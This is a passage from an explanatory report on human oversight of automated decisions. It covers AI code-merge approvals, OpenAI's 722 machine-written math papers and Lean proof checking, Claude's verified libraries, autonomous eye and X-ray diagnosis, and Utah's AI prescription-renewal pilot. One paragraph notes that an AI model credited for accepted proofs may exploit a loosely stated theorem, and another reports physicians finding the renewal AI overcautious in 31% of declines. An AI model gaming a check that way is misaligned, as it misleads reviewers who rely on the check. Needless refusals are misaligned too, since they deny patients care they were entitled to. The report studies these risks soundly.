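Manji therefore proposes changing which approvals count. The company would list only people as code owners and require a code owner's approval for every merge. Agents could still write code, comment and merge approved changes. Only people could change the protection settings, and they would have to keep their login details where no agent could use them. A log of which session took each action, and on whose instruction, would help investigators, but a note that an agent writes about its own authority isn't independent evidence that a person agreed.

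With these changes, the invoicing example would leave a much clearer record. The agent's account would open the pull request with the corrected date format, a second agent's account would post a review, and a colleague would approve it from an account that neither agent can access. The record would show an auditor that a person made the final decision, but not whether that person read the six lines or had developed the kind of habituation that Yu and colleagues suspected.

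Bashi AI had not made these changes three days after the study ended, so they are untested there. They would also require a person to approve every change again, including the 71. A company that doesn't want this could instead use separate accounts to let agents approve low-risk changes under their own names. It would then tell its auditor which approvals came from agents and have people check a sample of them.

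Anthropic's process is closer to this second option. Clinton recommends giving every agent a single-purpose identity with as few permissions as possible, and Anthropic's logs label automated approvals as automated. Test results in these logs are evidence that an auditor can check, but Manji's warning about notes that agents write themselves still applies to the AI's stated reasons for approving a change, which are only its own account of the decision.

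### OpenAI's blocking reviewer and Google DeepMind's 88%

At OpenAI, by contrast, every engineer's pull request goes through an automated AI security review that can block the merge without a person's involvement, according to Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026), a summary of a report in The New Stack. OpenAI had explained its reasons for automated review the previous December in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), which argued that agents were producing more code than people could thoroughly check, and that nobody should assume the code was correct or the agents trustworthy.

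Letting an AI reviewer block changes is much less risky than letting it approve them. If it wrongly objects, an engineer loses time. If it misses a fault, the change is no worse off than it would have been without the reviewer, provided that people still review it as carefully as before. They may not, as Thibault Sottiaux, an engineering lead at OpenAI, expects people to spend less time reviewing code and more time discussing plans before anyone writes the code. If people review a change less because the AI found no problem, the lack of an objection starts to work like an approval. GitHub now lets its Copilot reviewer submit explicit approvals that count towards a project's required number, as Manji notes.

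Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. This figure measures human involvement in making the code. It doesn't show whether people approved those changes or whether the other 12% merged without review, because an engineer can guide an agent closely without reading the finished code, or review a change that an agent produced without help. Manji's 27% measures approval of the finished change, so the two figures can't be used to rank the companies by how much they rely on human review.

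## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts and machine-checked proof

Verdicts from AI reviewers such as RADAR are probably right, but an organisation has to measure how often they are wrong. Mathematics allows a stricter check, because a small computer program can check each step of a proof and establish whether the conclusion follows. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written mathematics papers, fewer than half of which came with code for such a check.

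OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts on GitHub with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI said most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026).

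### What people checked before release

OpenAI says in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that it consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to release the results. It also set out procedures for revising and citing the papers, and included computer-checkable versions of many proofs. The announcement doesn't mention anyone reading each paper. The notes accompanying the files, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), say that the manuscripts are at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

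These statements show that OpenAI released papers before either a person or a computer had finished checking them. They don't show how many papers people read before release, and experts may well have studied the most important ones. OpenAI had been more cautious with an earlier set of ten results. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that people prepared those manuscripts with the model's help, and that the model then produced a computer-checkable version of every argument.

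In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* said of a set of research problems that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review". If an expert needed a week to review each of the 722 manuscripts in the October release, the work would take about 14 years full-time.

On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions, according to 金融界's Chinese news report *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). Leech and colleagues consider repairs of this kind normal in frontier mathematics.

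The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts. That figure covers only mistakes that someone found within a day and that OpenAI couldn't repair, so, like Vercel's count of reverts, it isn't an error rate.

None of the three withdrawn papers came with computer-checkable code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. This is weak evidence that the code helped. About 55% of all the papers had no such code, and the three withdrawals came from one error, so this result was more likely than not even if the code made no difference. The best reason to trust the checked proofs is how the checker works.

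### How Lean checks a proof

Most of the code was in Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says he uses Lean mainly for Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked. Mathematicians can use anything in the library in a new proof without proving it again.

Suppose someone wants to prove that the square of an odd number is odd.

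1. They define "odd". A whole number *n* is odd if there is a whole number *k* such that *n* = 2*k* + 1.
2. They write the statement: if *n* is odd, then *n*² is odd. At this point Lean checks only that the statement makes grammatical sense, and a false statement can pass.
3. They write the proof. By the definition, it has to supply a whole number *m* such that *n*² = 2*m* + 1. Since *n*² = (2*k* + 1)² = 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1, the number 2*k*² + 2*k* will do.
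4. Lean's *kernel*, the small program at its core, checks that each step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. If the proof had supplied 2*k*² + *k*, the two sides would differ by 2*k* and the kernel would reject it.

A proof may contain millions of such steps, and the kernel checks them all by the same rules, whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof and however many attempts failed first. The software that helps write the proof can be faulty, because the kernel checks its output. A reader therefore has to trust only the kernel.

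The kernel itself could be faulty. Buzzard notes that Lean has had a *soundness bug*, a flaw that could let it accept a false statement. De Moura (2026), Lean's creator, points out in the talk *Lean* that people can export proofs and check them independently. A false proof would then have to get past two programs with different code. Lean also lets users assume a statement without proving it, so a careful reader uses Lean to list every assumption behind a theorem.

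Machine-checked proof can save a great deal of human effort. One of OpenAI's papers takes 199 pages to prove a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. According to Leech and colleagues, the theorem's formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function involved. A reader can find out whether the theorem is true by reading those nine lines and running the check, but must still read the 199 pages to learn why it is true.

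Running the check can be hard, though. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, and he couldn't confirm anything until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in isolation, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

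The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Suppose the claim is that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. A number is prime if it is greater than 1 and no whole number strictly between 1 and itself divides it.

Now suppose the Lean definition of a prime leaves out "greater than 1". The number 1 then counts as prime, because there are no numbers between 1 and 1 that could divide it. Since 1 also divides every number, the proof can give 1 as the "prime factor" of 12, 35 or any other number. Lean would correctly accept this proof, because the conclusion follows from the definition. But the proof would establish nothing about real prime factors, and someone who read only the theorem would miss the mistake, because it is in the definition.

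Xena gives an example of the opposite mistake. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. Buzzard writes it in Lean without the word "positive". Lean's whole numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any proof of it.

So a mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous than one that makes it false, because the proof still succeeds, whereas a false statement tends to be noticed when its proof fails. An AI model that gets credit for every accepted proof may also exploit a mistake that makes the statement easier, whether or not anyone intended it to.

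In May 2024 Kim Morrison, who works on formal mathematics, found an example of this in a paper on AI-written proofs. A supposed olympiad problem used the wrong square-root function, one that returned only whole numbers, and a trivial proof was enough. Huajian Xin replied that the set of test problems still contained errors (Lean community, *Zulip Chat Archive*, 2024).

Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in it matched the original problems. In mid-November, Buzzard said that many necessary checks had still not been done, although he had no reason to expect them to fail.

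He also found that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, and Buzzard considers the corollary impressive. But a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem. About 45% of the papers have some Lean code. If the main theorem is missing from the same proportion of these, 38 in 290, then only about 39% of all the papers have a formal version of their main result.

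Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. In October the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. To understand what the code claims, a person has to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the "sporadic" groups, which don't belong to any of the regular families. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

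That evidence helps rule out some mistakes more than others. If a definition described the wrong group, a real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. But if a definition were loose enough to cover extra groups, the theorem would be weaker than intended and Lean could still accept the proof.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

The same method can replace some reading of code. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Such work used to take years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system.

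*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project. OSS-Fuzz uses *fuzzing*, in which a small test program feeds a library huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can find faults, but it can't show that none remain, because it tries only some of the possible inputs.

Claude and its tools turned these tests into formal statements. According to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), on the Russian news site OpenNET, Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would crash the test program. The proofs were about 180 million lines long and written in Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured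 text files.

Nobody could review 180 million lines, and nobody needs to if the checker accepts them. But the guarantee has several limits:

- It covers memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. It doesn't show that the library gives the right answers.
- It covers the parts of the library that the test program uses, running one task at a time. A program that uses other functions, or runs several tasks at once, could still crash.
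- It applies to code compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that most phones and servers don't use. The same source code compiled for another processor needs its own proof.
- In some cases Claude had to fix the library first, so the proof doesn't cover people who still run the old version.

On the invoicing website, a proof of this kind could show that the date function never crashes, but the function could still print every Canadian date in the wrong order. To rule that out, someone would have to state the correct order as a formal rule, and a mistake in that rule would have the same effect as the missing condition in the definition of a prime.

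Claude did prove that one piece of software, the zlib compression code in Linux, gives correct results as defined by a published technical standard. Engineers had already agreed on this detailed description of what the code should do, but most business software has no such description. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the difficult part. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but the limits of the 123 proofs support their argument.

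### Who should read the papers and who answers for errors

Many mathematicians admired the results. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens called them "almost unbelievable" and expected mathematics to change massively. Roman Sauer recognised a technique of his own in the solutions to two very different problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative". Specialist readers like Sauer can also recognise where an idea came from and what else it might be good for, which checking a proof in Lean doesn't show.

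Others objected to the way OpenAI released the work. An association of professional mathematicians, which 金融界 calls 人类数学协会 (roughly, Human Mathematics Association), said that mathematicians had not asked for it. The association called publishing over 700 documents at once a display of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Fields Medalist Terence Tao reposted the statement. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, adds that the burden of checking the results falls on other people. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) describes a fear that AI could undermine peer review, in which experts read a paper before a journal publishes it.

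One reply is that no researcher can personally verify every result, so mathematicians have always relied on one another, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out. Lean can replace part of that trust with a check that anyone with a large enough computer can repeat. Taylor has also published instructions for mathematicians to check their own papers in Lean using AI. If authors did this routinely, referees could spend less time looking for errors and more time judging whether a result is interesting and whether its formal statement is right.

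In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and other experts in formal mathematics (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but warn that a rushed one would probably do "lasting damage". One reason for care is that a mistake in a definition can affect every theorem that uses it.

An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the company welcomes scrutiny, tries to correct mistakes promptly and withdraws papers it can't repair. OpenAI has also promised to fund workshops on understanding major AI results. The company has taken responsibility for corrections, but it still depends on outside mathematicians to find many of the mistakes. With an ordinary paper, they could ask the author why a step works, but OpenAI hasn't released the model, and Leech and colleagues found that the company published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for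 only ten results.

Mistakes also matter more when papers depend on each other, as the sign error showed. One of the most important papers in the release concerns whether any algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, and it relies on two other new results from the same release. An expert who found no mistakes in its 62 pages would still not know whether the theorem was true until someone had checked the other two papers.

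## Diagnoses and prescription renewals issued without a clinician

Regulators judge a diagnostic system by its error rates in a trial, then decide which patients may get its results without a specialist's opinion. They rely on error rates because medicine has no equivalent of a proof checker, which can establish that a particular proof is valid. A second test of the same patient can also be wrong.

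In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), the first AI system in any specialty to give a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that affects about a third of people with diabetes and can blind them. Regular screening prevents 95% of the vision loss, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, but many patients are never screened, partly because there are too few eye specialists.

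### The IDx-DR trial

A trained operator in a primary care clinic photographs the patient's retinas, and the software analyses the photographs while the patient is still there. If it finds more than mild retinopathy, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. If it doesn't, the patient returns for another test in a year.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports the study behind the authorisation. The study enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy. The investigators compared the software's results with a more thorough examination, in which certified photographers took wide-angle stereoscopic photographs and cross-sectional scans of each retina. Graders at a specialist centre in Wisconsin then scored the disease on a standard scale.

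The investigators set minimum thresholds in advance for *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom the system detects, and *specificity*, the share of people without it whom the system clears.

| Measure | Bar | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The system passed the preset bars for both sensitivity and specificity, but the sensitivity figure is less precise because only 198 participants had more than mild retinopathy. The true sensitivity could be a few points below the bar. The system obtained usable images from 96.1% of participants. Michael Abràmoff, who led the trial, founded the company that makes IDx-DR, but the preset bars and outside graders reduce the risk of bias.

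The FDA authorised the system only for adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, like the participants in the trial. Its 2018 announcement also excluded patients who were pregnant, had symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, or had undergone eye surgery, injections or laser treatment. Many of the excluded patients need a specialist regardless of the software's result.

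The trial result also applies only to the camera and software version tested. The maker's newer handheld system takes one picture of each eye instead of two, and the pictures have less contrast and cover less of the retina. The company therefore funded a separate study at eight primary care sites in 2023, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. Enrolling the patients took about nine months, whereas a software company that updates its AI reviewer can rerun old test cases in an afternoon.

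### Why false alarms are easier to tolerate than missed cases

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 10% of whom have more than mild retinopathy. With a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%, the results would be:

| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 87 | 13 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 81 | 819 | 900 |
| Total | 168 | 832 | 1,000 |

The system misses 13 cases, and 81 of its 168 positive results (48%) are wrong. Although it is right about nine times in ten, healthy patients outnumber sick ones nine to one, so a small error rate among them produces almost as many false positives as there are true ones. In the trial, where 23.8% of participants had the disease, only about a quarter of positive results would be wrong by the same calculation.

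The false positives are tolerable because a specialist examines each of them. The 81 healthy patients lose some time and probably worry before the specialist tells them that they don't have the disease. The clinic can also use the specialist's findings to track what share of positives are wrong, so somebody would probably notice if that share rose from half to three quarters.

Nobody examines the 13 missed patients, who get the same reassuring result as 819 healthy people. Missing the disease at an early stage may do little harm if the next year's test detects it. If errors in successive years were unrelated, the system would miss about 1.7% of cases in both years. But the errors may well be related, because whatever obscured the disease in the first photograph could also obscure it in the next.

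The clinic could audit its negative results by sending a sample of those patients to a specialist, but the sample would have to be large. A random 5% of the 832 negatives is about 42 people, and an audit of that size would miss all 13 cases about half the time. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that removing the clinician from eye screening increases access but also removes the continual feedback from the clinician's readings.

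### Liability and use in practice

The maker accepts liability for the system by contract, in place of the clinicians who use it. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement innovative but exceptional. It makes sense because a family doctor usually can't check a reading of the retina, and it gives the maker a financial reason to keep errors rare. The clinic still has its own duties, such as referring patients who test positive, and a failure to refer is not a software error.

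The maker reports that more than 1,000 US clinics have the system. Its clearest demonstrated benefit is that more people get tested. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* explains that the result arrives during the visit and passes directly into the patient's health record, so nobody has to wait for someone elsewhere to read the images. In the ACCESS trial, Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned young people with diabetes to an AI eye test at their diabetes clinic or to the usual referral. Everyone offered the AI test completed screening, compared with 22% of those given the referral.

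The AI group could be tested on the spot, while the others had to make another appointment, which helps explain the 100% figure. That convenience is also the main reason to use the system. A more important limit is that only 16 of the 25 young people with an abnormal AI result went on to see an eye specialist. Nobody checked whether the other nine results were true or false positives, so in practice referral corrects fewer errors than the worked example assumes.

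Other makers have followed. EyeArt received FDA clearance in 2020. In a separate test on 30,405 English screening episodes, it detected 95.7% of the retinopathy that needed referral. That figure isn't directly comparable with IDx-DR's 87.2%, because the patients, photographs and reference standard differed. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three pivotal studies of another system, AEYE-DS, in over 1,200 patients. Several of the researchers work for the system's maker.

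### Chest X-rays that only the software reads

Autonomous reading has spread less in radiology. A chest X-ray can show dozens of conditions, from a broken rib to an early tumour, and reporting one as normal means ruling out all of them. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, therefore issues reports only for scans it classifies as normal with high confidence, and a radiologist reads the rest. In 2022, ChestLink received the CE mark, which allows it to be sold in Europe as a medical device.

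Hospitals are meant to introduce the software in stages. Oxipit first runs it on a hospital's old scans, then on new ones under supervision, and only then lets it issue reports alone. The first two stages resemble the shadow mode that Vercel used for code.

Louis Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink in 2023 on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists decided which scans were abnormal. The software's output would have had these effects:

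| Specialists' verdict | Reported as normal by software | Sent to a radiologist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 120 | 309 | 429 |
| Abnormal | 10 | 1,090 | 1,100 |
| Total | 130 | 1,399 | 1,529 |

The software identified 99.1% of the abnormal scans, but it also sent most of the normal ones to a radiologist. It would have spared radiologists about 8.5% of their readings, probably the quickest ones.

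Ten of the 130 automatic reports, or 7.7%, would still have been wrong, because nearly three quarters of these hospital patients had abnormal scans. Suppose a family doctors' X-ray service had 1,000 patients, only 200 of them with abnormal scans. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the software would issue about 226 automatic reports, of which about two would be wrong. Where ChestLink is used may therefore matter as much as its accuracy.

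The radiologists' original reports had mentioned an abnormality in only 72.3% of the abnormal scans. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a radiologist may leave out a trivial or long-known finding, but the figure makes it hard to argue that ten misses are worse than normal care.

Radiologists' professional bodies have nonetheless opposed autonomous reporting. In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America told the FDA that the agency was unlikely to be able to assure the safety of such systems without more rigorous testing and surveillance. One of the profession's main objections is that hospitals have no reliable way to detect drift. A new X-ray machine or a different mix of patients could make the software less accurate, and once radiologists stop reading the scans it classifies as normal, hospitals no longer have the human readings that would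 reveal the change.

A hospital can track the share of scans that the software reports as normal, which would reveal a sudden change but not a slow rise in misses. Radiologists could instead audit a sample of the automatic reports by rereading the scans, but to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the error rate from 1% to 2%, they would need about 2,300 reports from before the change and 2,300 from after it. A small hospital might take years to issue that many. The objection therefore seems strong for a single hospital and weaker for a software maker or health service that can pool audits from many hospitals.

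Automated eye tests and automated X-ray reports also differ in what the patient would otherwise have had. Many people who get an automated eye test would have had no eye examination that year, so even a test that misses 13% of cases finds disease that nobody was looking for. A radiologist would normally have read a hospital patient's X-ray. An automatic report removes that reading, so it is justified only if the radiologist's time is better spent on other scans.

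As of 2025, the FDA had not authorised any system to report chest X-rays without a radiologist. In 2026, autonomous diagnosis is well established for diabetic eye disease, with several competing products. For chest X-rays, the evidence supports autonomous reporting only of the scans that look most clearly normal.

### Utah's prescription renewals

A prescription renewal leads directly to treatment because the pharmacy can dispense the drug once it receives the renewal, whereas an eye test or X-ray report gives someone information to act on. In December 2025, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the startup Doctronic renews prescriptions. State and federal laws don't technically allow an AI program to do this, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. Other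 US states, by contrast, have passed laws that require a clinician for insurance denials.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic's prescription renewals. Despite the title, the parties had signed it by 24 October 2025. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the label with pharmacy dispensing records from the Surescripts network, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It can approve a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refer the request to a physician. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. The charge is $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

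The agreement covers 192 drugs in nine classes, including birth control, blood thinners and common treatments for high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes, asthma and depression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

The last exclusion is less strict than it sounds. The list contains metformin, a diabetes drug, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The memorandum mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin and thyroid tests as useful in renewal decisions, and it proposes requiring laboratory results for several other drugs already on the list.

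### How many renewals a physician must review

Press reports gave a reassuring account of how the system would earn its independence. Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*, reported that a doctor would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category before the AI could process that category alone. Dinsmore, a law firm, gave the same figure for each drug class. The signed agreement has a much lower requirement of 250 *patients* in total:

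| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has been issued |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase three, Doctronic must also analyse the referred cases every quarter and review the system's performance and clinical outcomes every year. The agreement requires review of every renewal in phase two, and state officials have described that phase in similar terms, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a 10% sample.

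The difference between 250 patients and 250 renewals per drug class matters because a system can be safe with one kind of drug and unsafe with another. With nine classes, the reported rule would require at least 2,250 reviewed renewals. Under the agreement, nearly all of the first 250 patients could be asking for blood pressure tablets and statins.

Blood thinners and similar drugs make up five of the 192 entries on the list. If the first 250 patients each renewed one drug, spread evenly over the list, about six or seven would be renewing one of these five. After 250 renewals without a serious error, the upper bound on the overall rate of serious errors is about 1.2% by the rule of three. For a drug class with only six renewals, all without a serious error, the bound is about 39%. A good overall record would therefore provide almost no evidence about the error rate for drugs where a mistake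 could cause a serious bleed.

Meta avoids this problem by judging each runbook on its own record. A similar rule for prescriptions would release each class separately and require more evidence where an error could do more harm. Rarely used drugs would take longer and might never reach 250 renewals, in which case physicians would keep handling them.

The agreement also has no numerical pass marks. For example, it requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the AI, but not to reach a particular rate before the next phase. Utah officials can therefore decide what counts as safe after seeing the data, whereas the IDx-DR investigators had to commit to 85% and 82.5% before they saw any results.

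### Insurance and liability

Doctronic told Nolan that it had a malpractice insurance policy covering the AI, which would hold the system to the same legal standards as a doctor. The agreement doesn't require such a policy, but it lets patients keep all their legal remedies against the company and requires Doctronic to protect the state offices involved from claims. It also shields physicians from state discipline if they are only the named prescriber on the AI's renewals and don't deal with the patient.

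Doctronic stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Liability insurance normally pays only when the insured company is liable, so if a court had upheld those terms, Doctronic's policy might have paid an injured patient very little. In May 2026 the policy office proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause and stop applying the cap to renewals in the pilot. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists updated terms "to clarify liability" among the pilot's improvements.

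### Results so far

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI would renew about 720. The first physician would want more information on about 65 of these, and about 22 would have neither physician's approval.

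The 91% is the more useful figure because the second physician reviewed only the disagreements, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed some of the renewals that the first had approved, they might have objected to a few. According to the state's slides, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging, but how often doctors agree depends partly on how closely they look.

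The reviewers worked for Doctronic and knew what the AI had recommended, so they may have relied on it as the students in Skitka's flight experiments did. They also judged each case on the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about dizziness, or the patient forgot to mention a new drug, the physician would have seen no sign of a problem in the record. The state has since started an independent evaluation, which could avoid the reviewers' possible bias but would need its own contact with patients to find information missing from the records.

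Doctronic's earlier claim that the system matched clinicians 99.2% of the time is even weaker evidence. According to the company's proposal, that figure is for treatment plans in a study of 500 urgent-care video and chat consultations, where the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. Those patients had new complaints, whereas on actual renewals the system matched clinicians 91% of the time.

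When the AI declined to renew a prescription, physicians considered it overly cautious in 31% of the cases they assessed. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients refused for no good reason, but it would also change the system that physicians had tested, so it would be sensible to restart the count of reviewed patients after any such change.

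About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who attacked the system found vulnerabilities, though the office thought the system's guardrails made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

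As with Meta's runbooks, the clean record is partly due to the people who reviewed each case. The pilot was still in phase one about seven months into the partnership, although Nolan's article opened by saying that an AI was now prescribing with no doctor required.

### The doctors' objections and the state's replies

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of it only after launch. It argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, notice side effects and check whether the drug still works, so a patient who keeps renewing without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. A commentator quoted by Drug Topics (2026) said that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but Doctronic's system can't.

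The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician still approved every renewal, that medical specialists had vetted the plan, and that patients must see a clinician regularly. The first point is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but it doesn't answer the objection to the later phases, when physicians would see a renewal only after it was issued or not at all.

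The policy office gave a better reply in its memorandum of 6 May, arguing that the board was comparing the AI with an ideal. Covering doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, based on the pharmacy's own records. People who run out of medicine can also come to harm. By one estimate, about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular doctor. Without an automated decision, patients like these may get no care, as may people who skip eye screening.

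The memorandum also concedes that this comparison is limited. A pharmacist meets the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Old test results and trends matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot is meant for. Even so, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage, rather than require, patients to share their full medical records or have a free video appointment, and that it record why any patient declines. One of the office's reasons was that physicians were reviewing every renewal in phase one. That reason no longer applies in phase three, so the office would need to reconsider before then whether to require the records.

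For the riskiest drugs the memorandum proposes much stricter conditions, which amount to separate risk tiers within the list:

| Drug | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and other drugs for irregular heartbeat | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel (which reduce clotting) | Questions about bleeding before each refill; current laboratory results; a physician visit at about day 90 and reviews twice a year |
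| Chlorthalidone (blood pressure) | Blood test within 30 days of the first refill; a physician visit at day 90 |
| Long-term prednisone (a steroid) | A physician visit at day 60, then every quarter |

According to its later slides, the state removed one drug and clarified the process for others. It made these changes after launch, in response to outside criticism, and they address the doctors' most specific complaints.

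John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, gave Nolan a broader objection, which is that a small error rate becomes real harm at scale. Doctronic's founders hoped for tens of thousands of patients in the first year. Suppose the system issued 10,000 renewals in phase three and ten of them were dangerous. A random audit of 5% of the renewals would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a random audit of 10% would miss them all about 35% of the time. An audit weighted towards blood thinners and similar drugs would do better. Pharmacists would be a further check, because the agreement requires Doctronic to label the AI's renewals and lets pharmacists refer any of them to a physician.

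The agreement ran for 12 months, so the pilot needed an extension to continue past 24 October 2026. In October, Utah approved three more pilots in its wider programme, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). All three could eventually run without human review, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*.

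In every Doctronic renewal, a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug, and the patient has usually taken it without serious trouble. The acne pilot removes this safeguard by having the AI make the diagnosis and choose the drug for a first prescription. Even an excellent record on renewals would be weak evidence that the AI can do both correctly.

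## Robodebt and the legal right to human review

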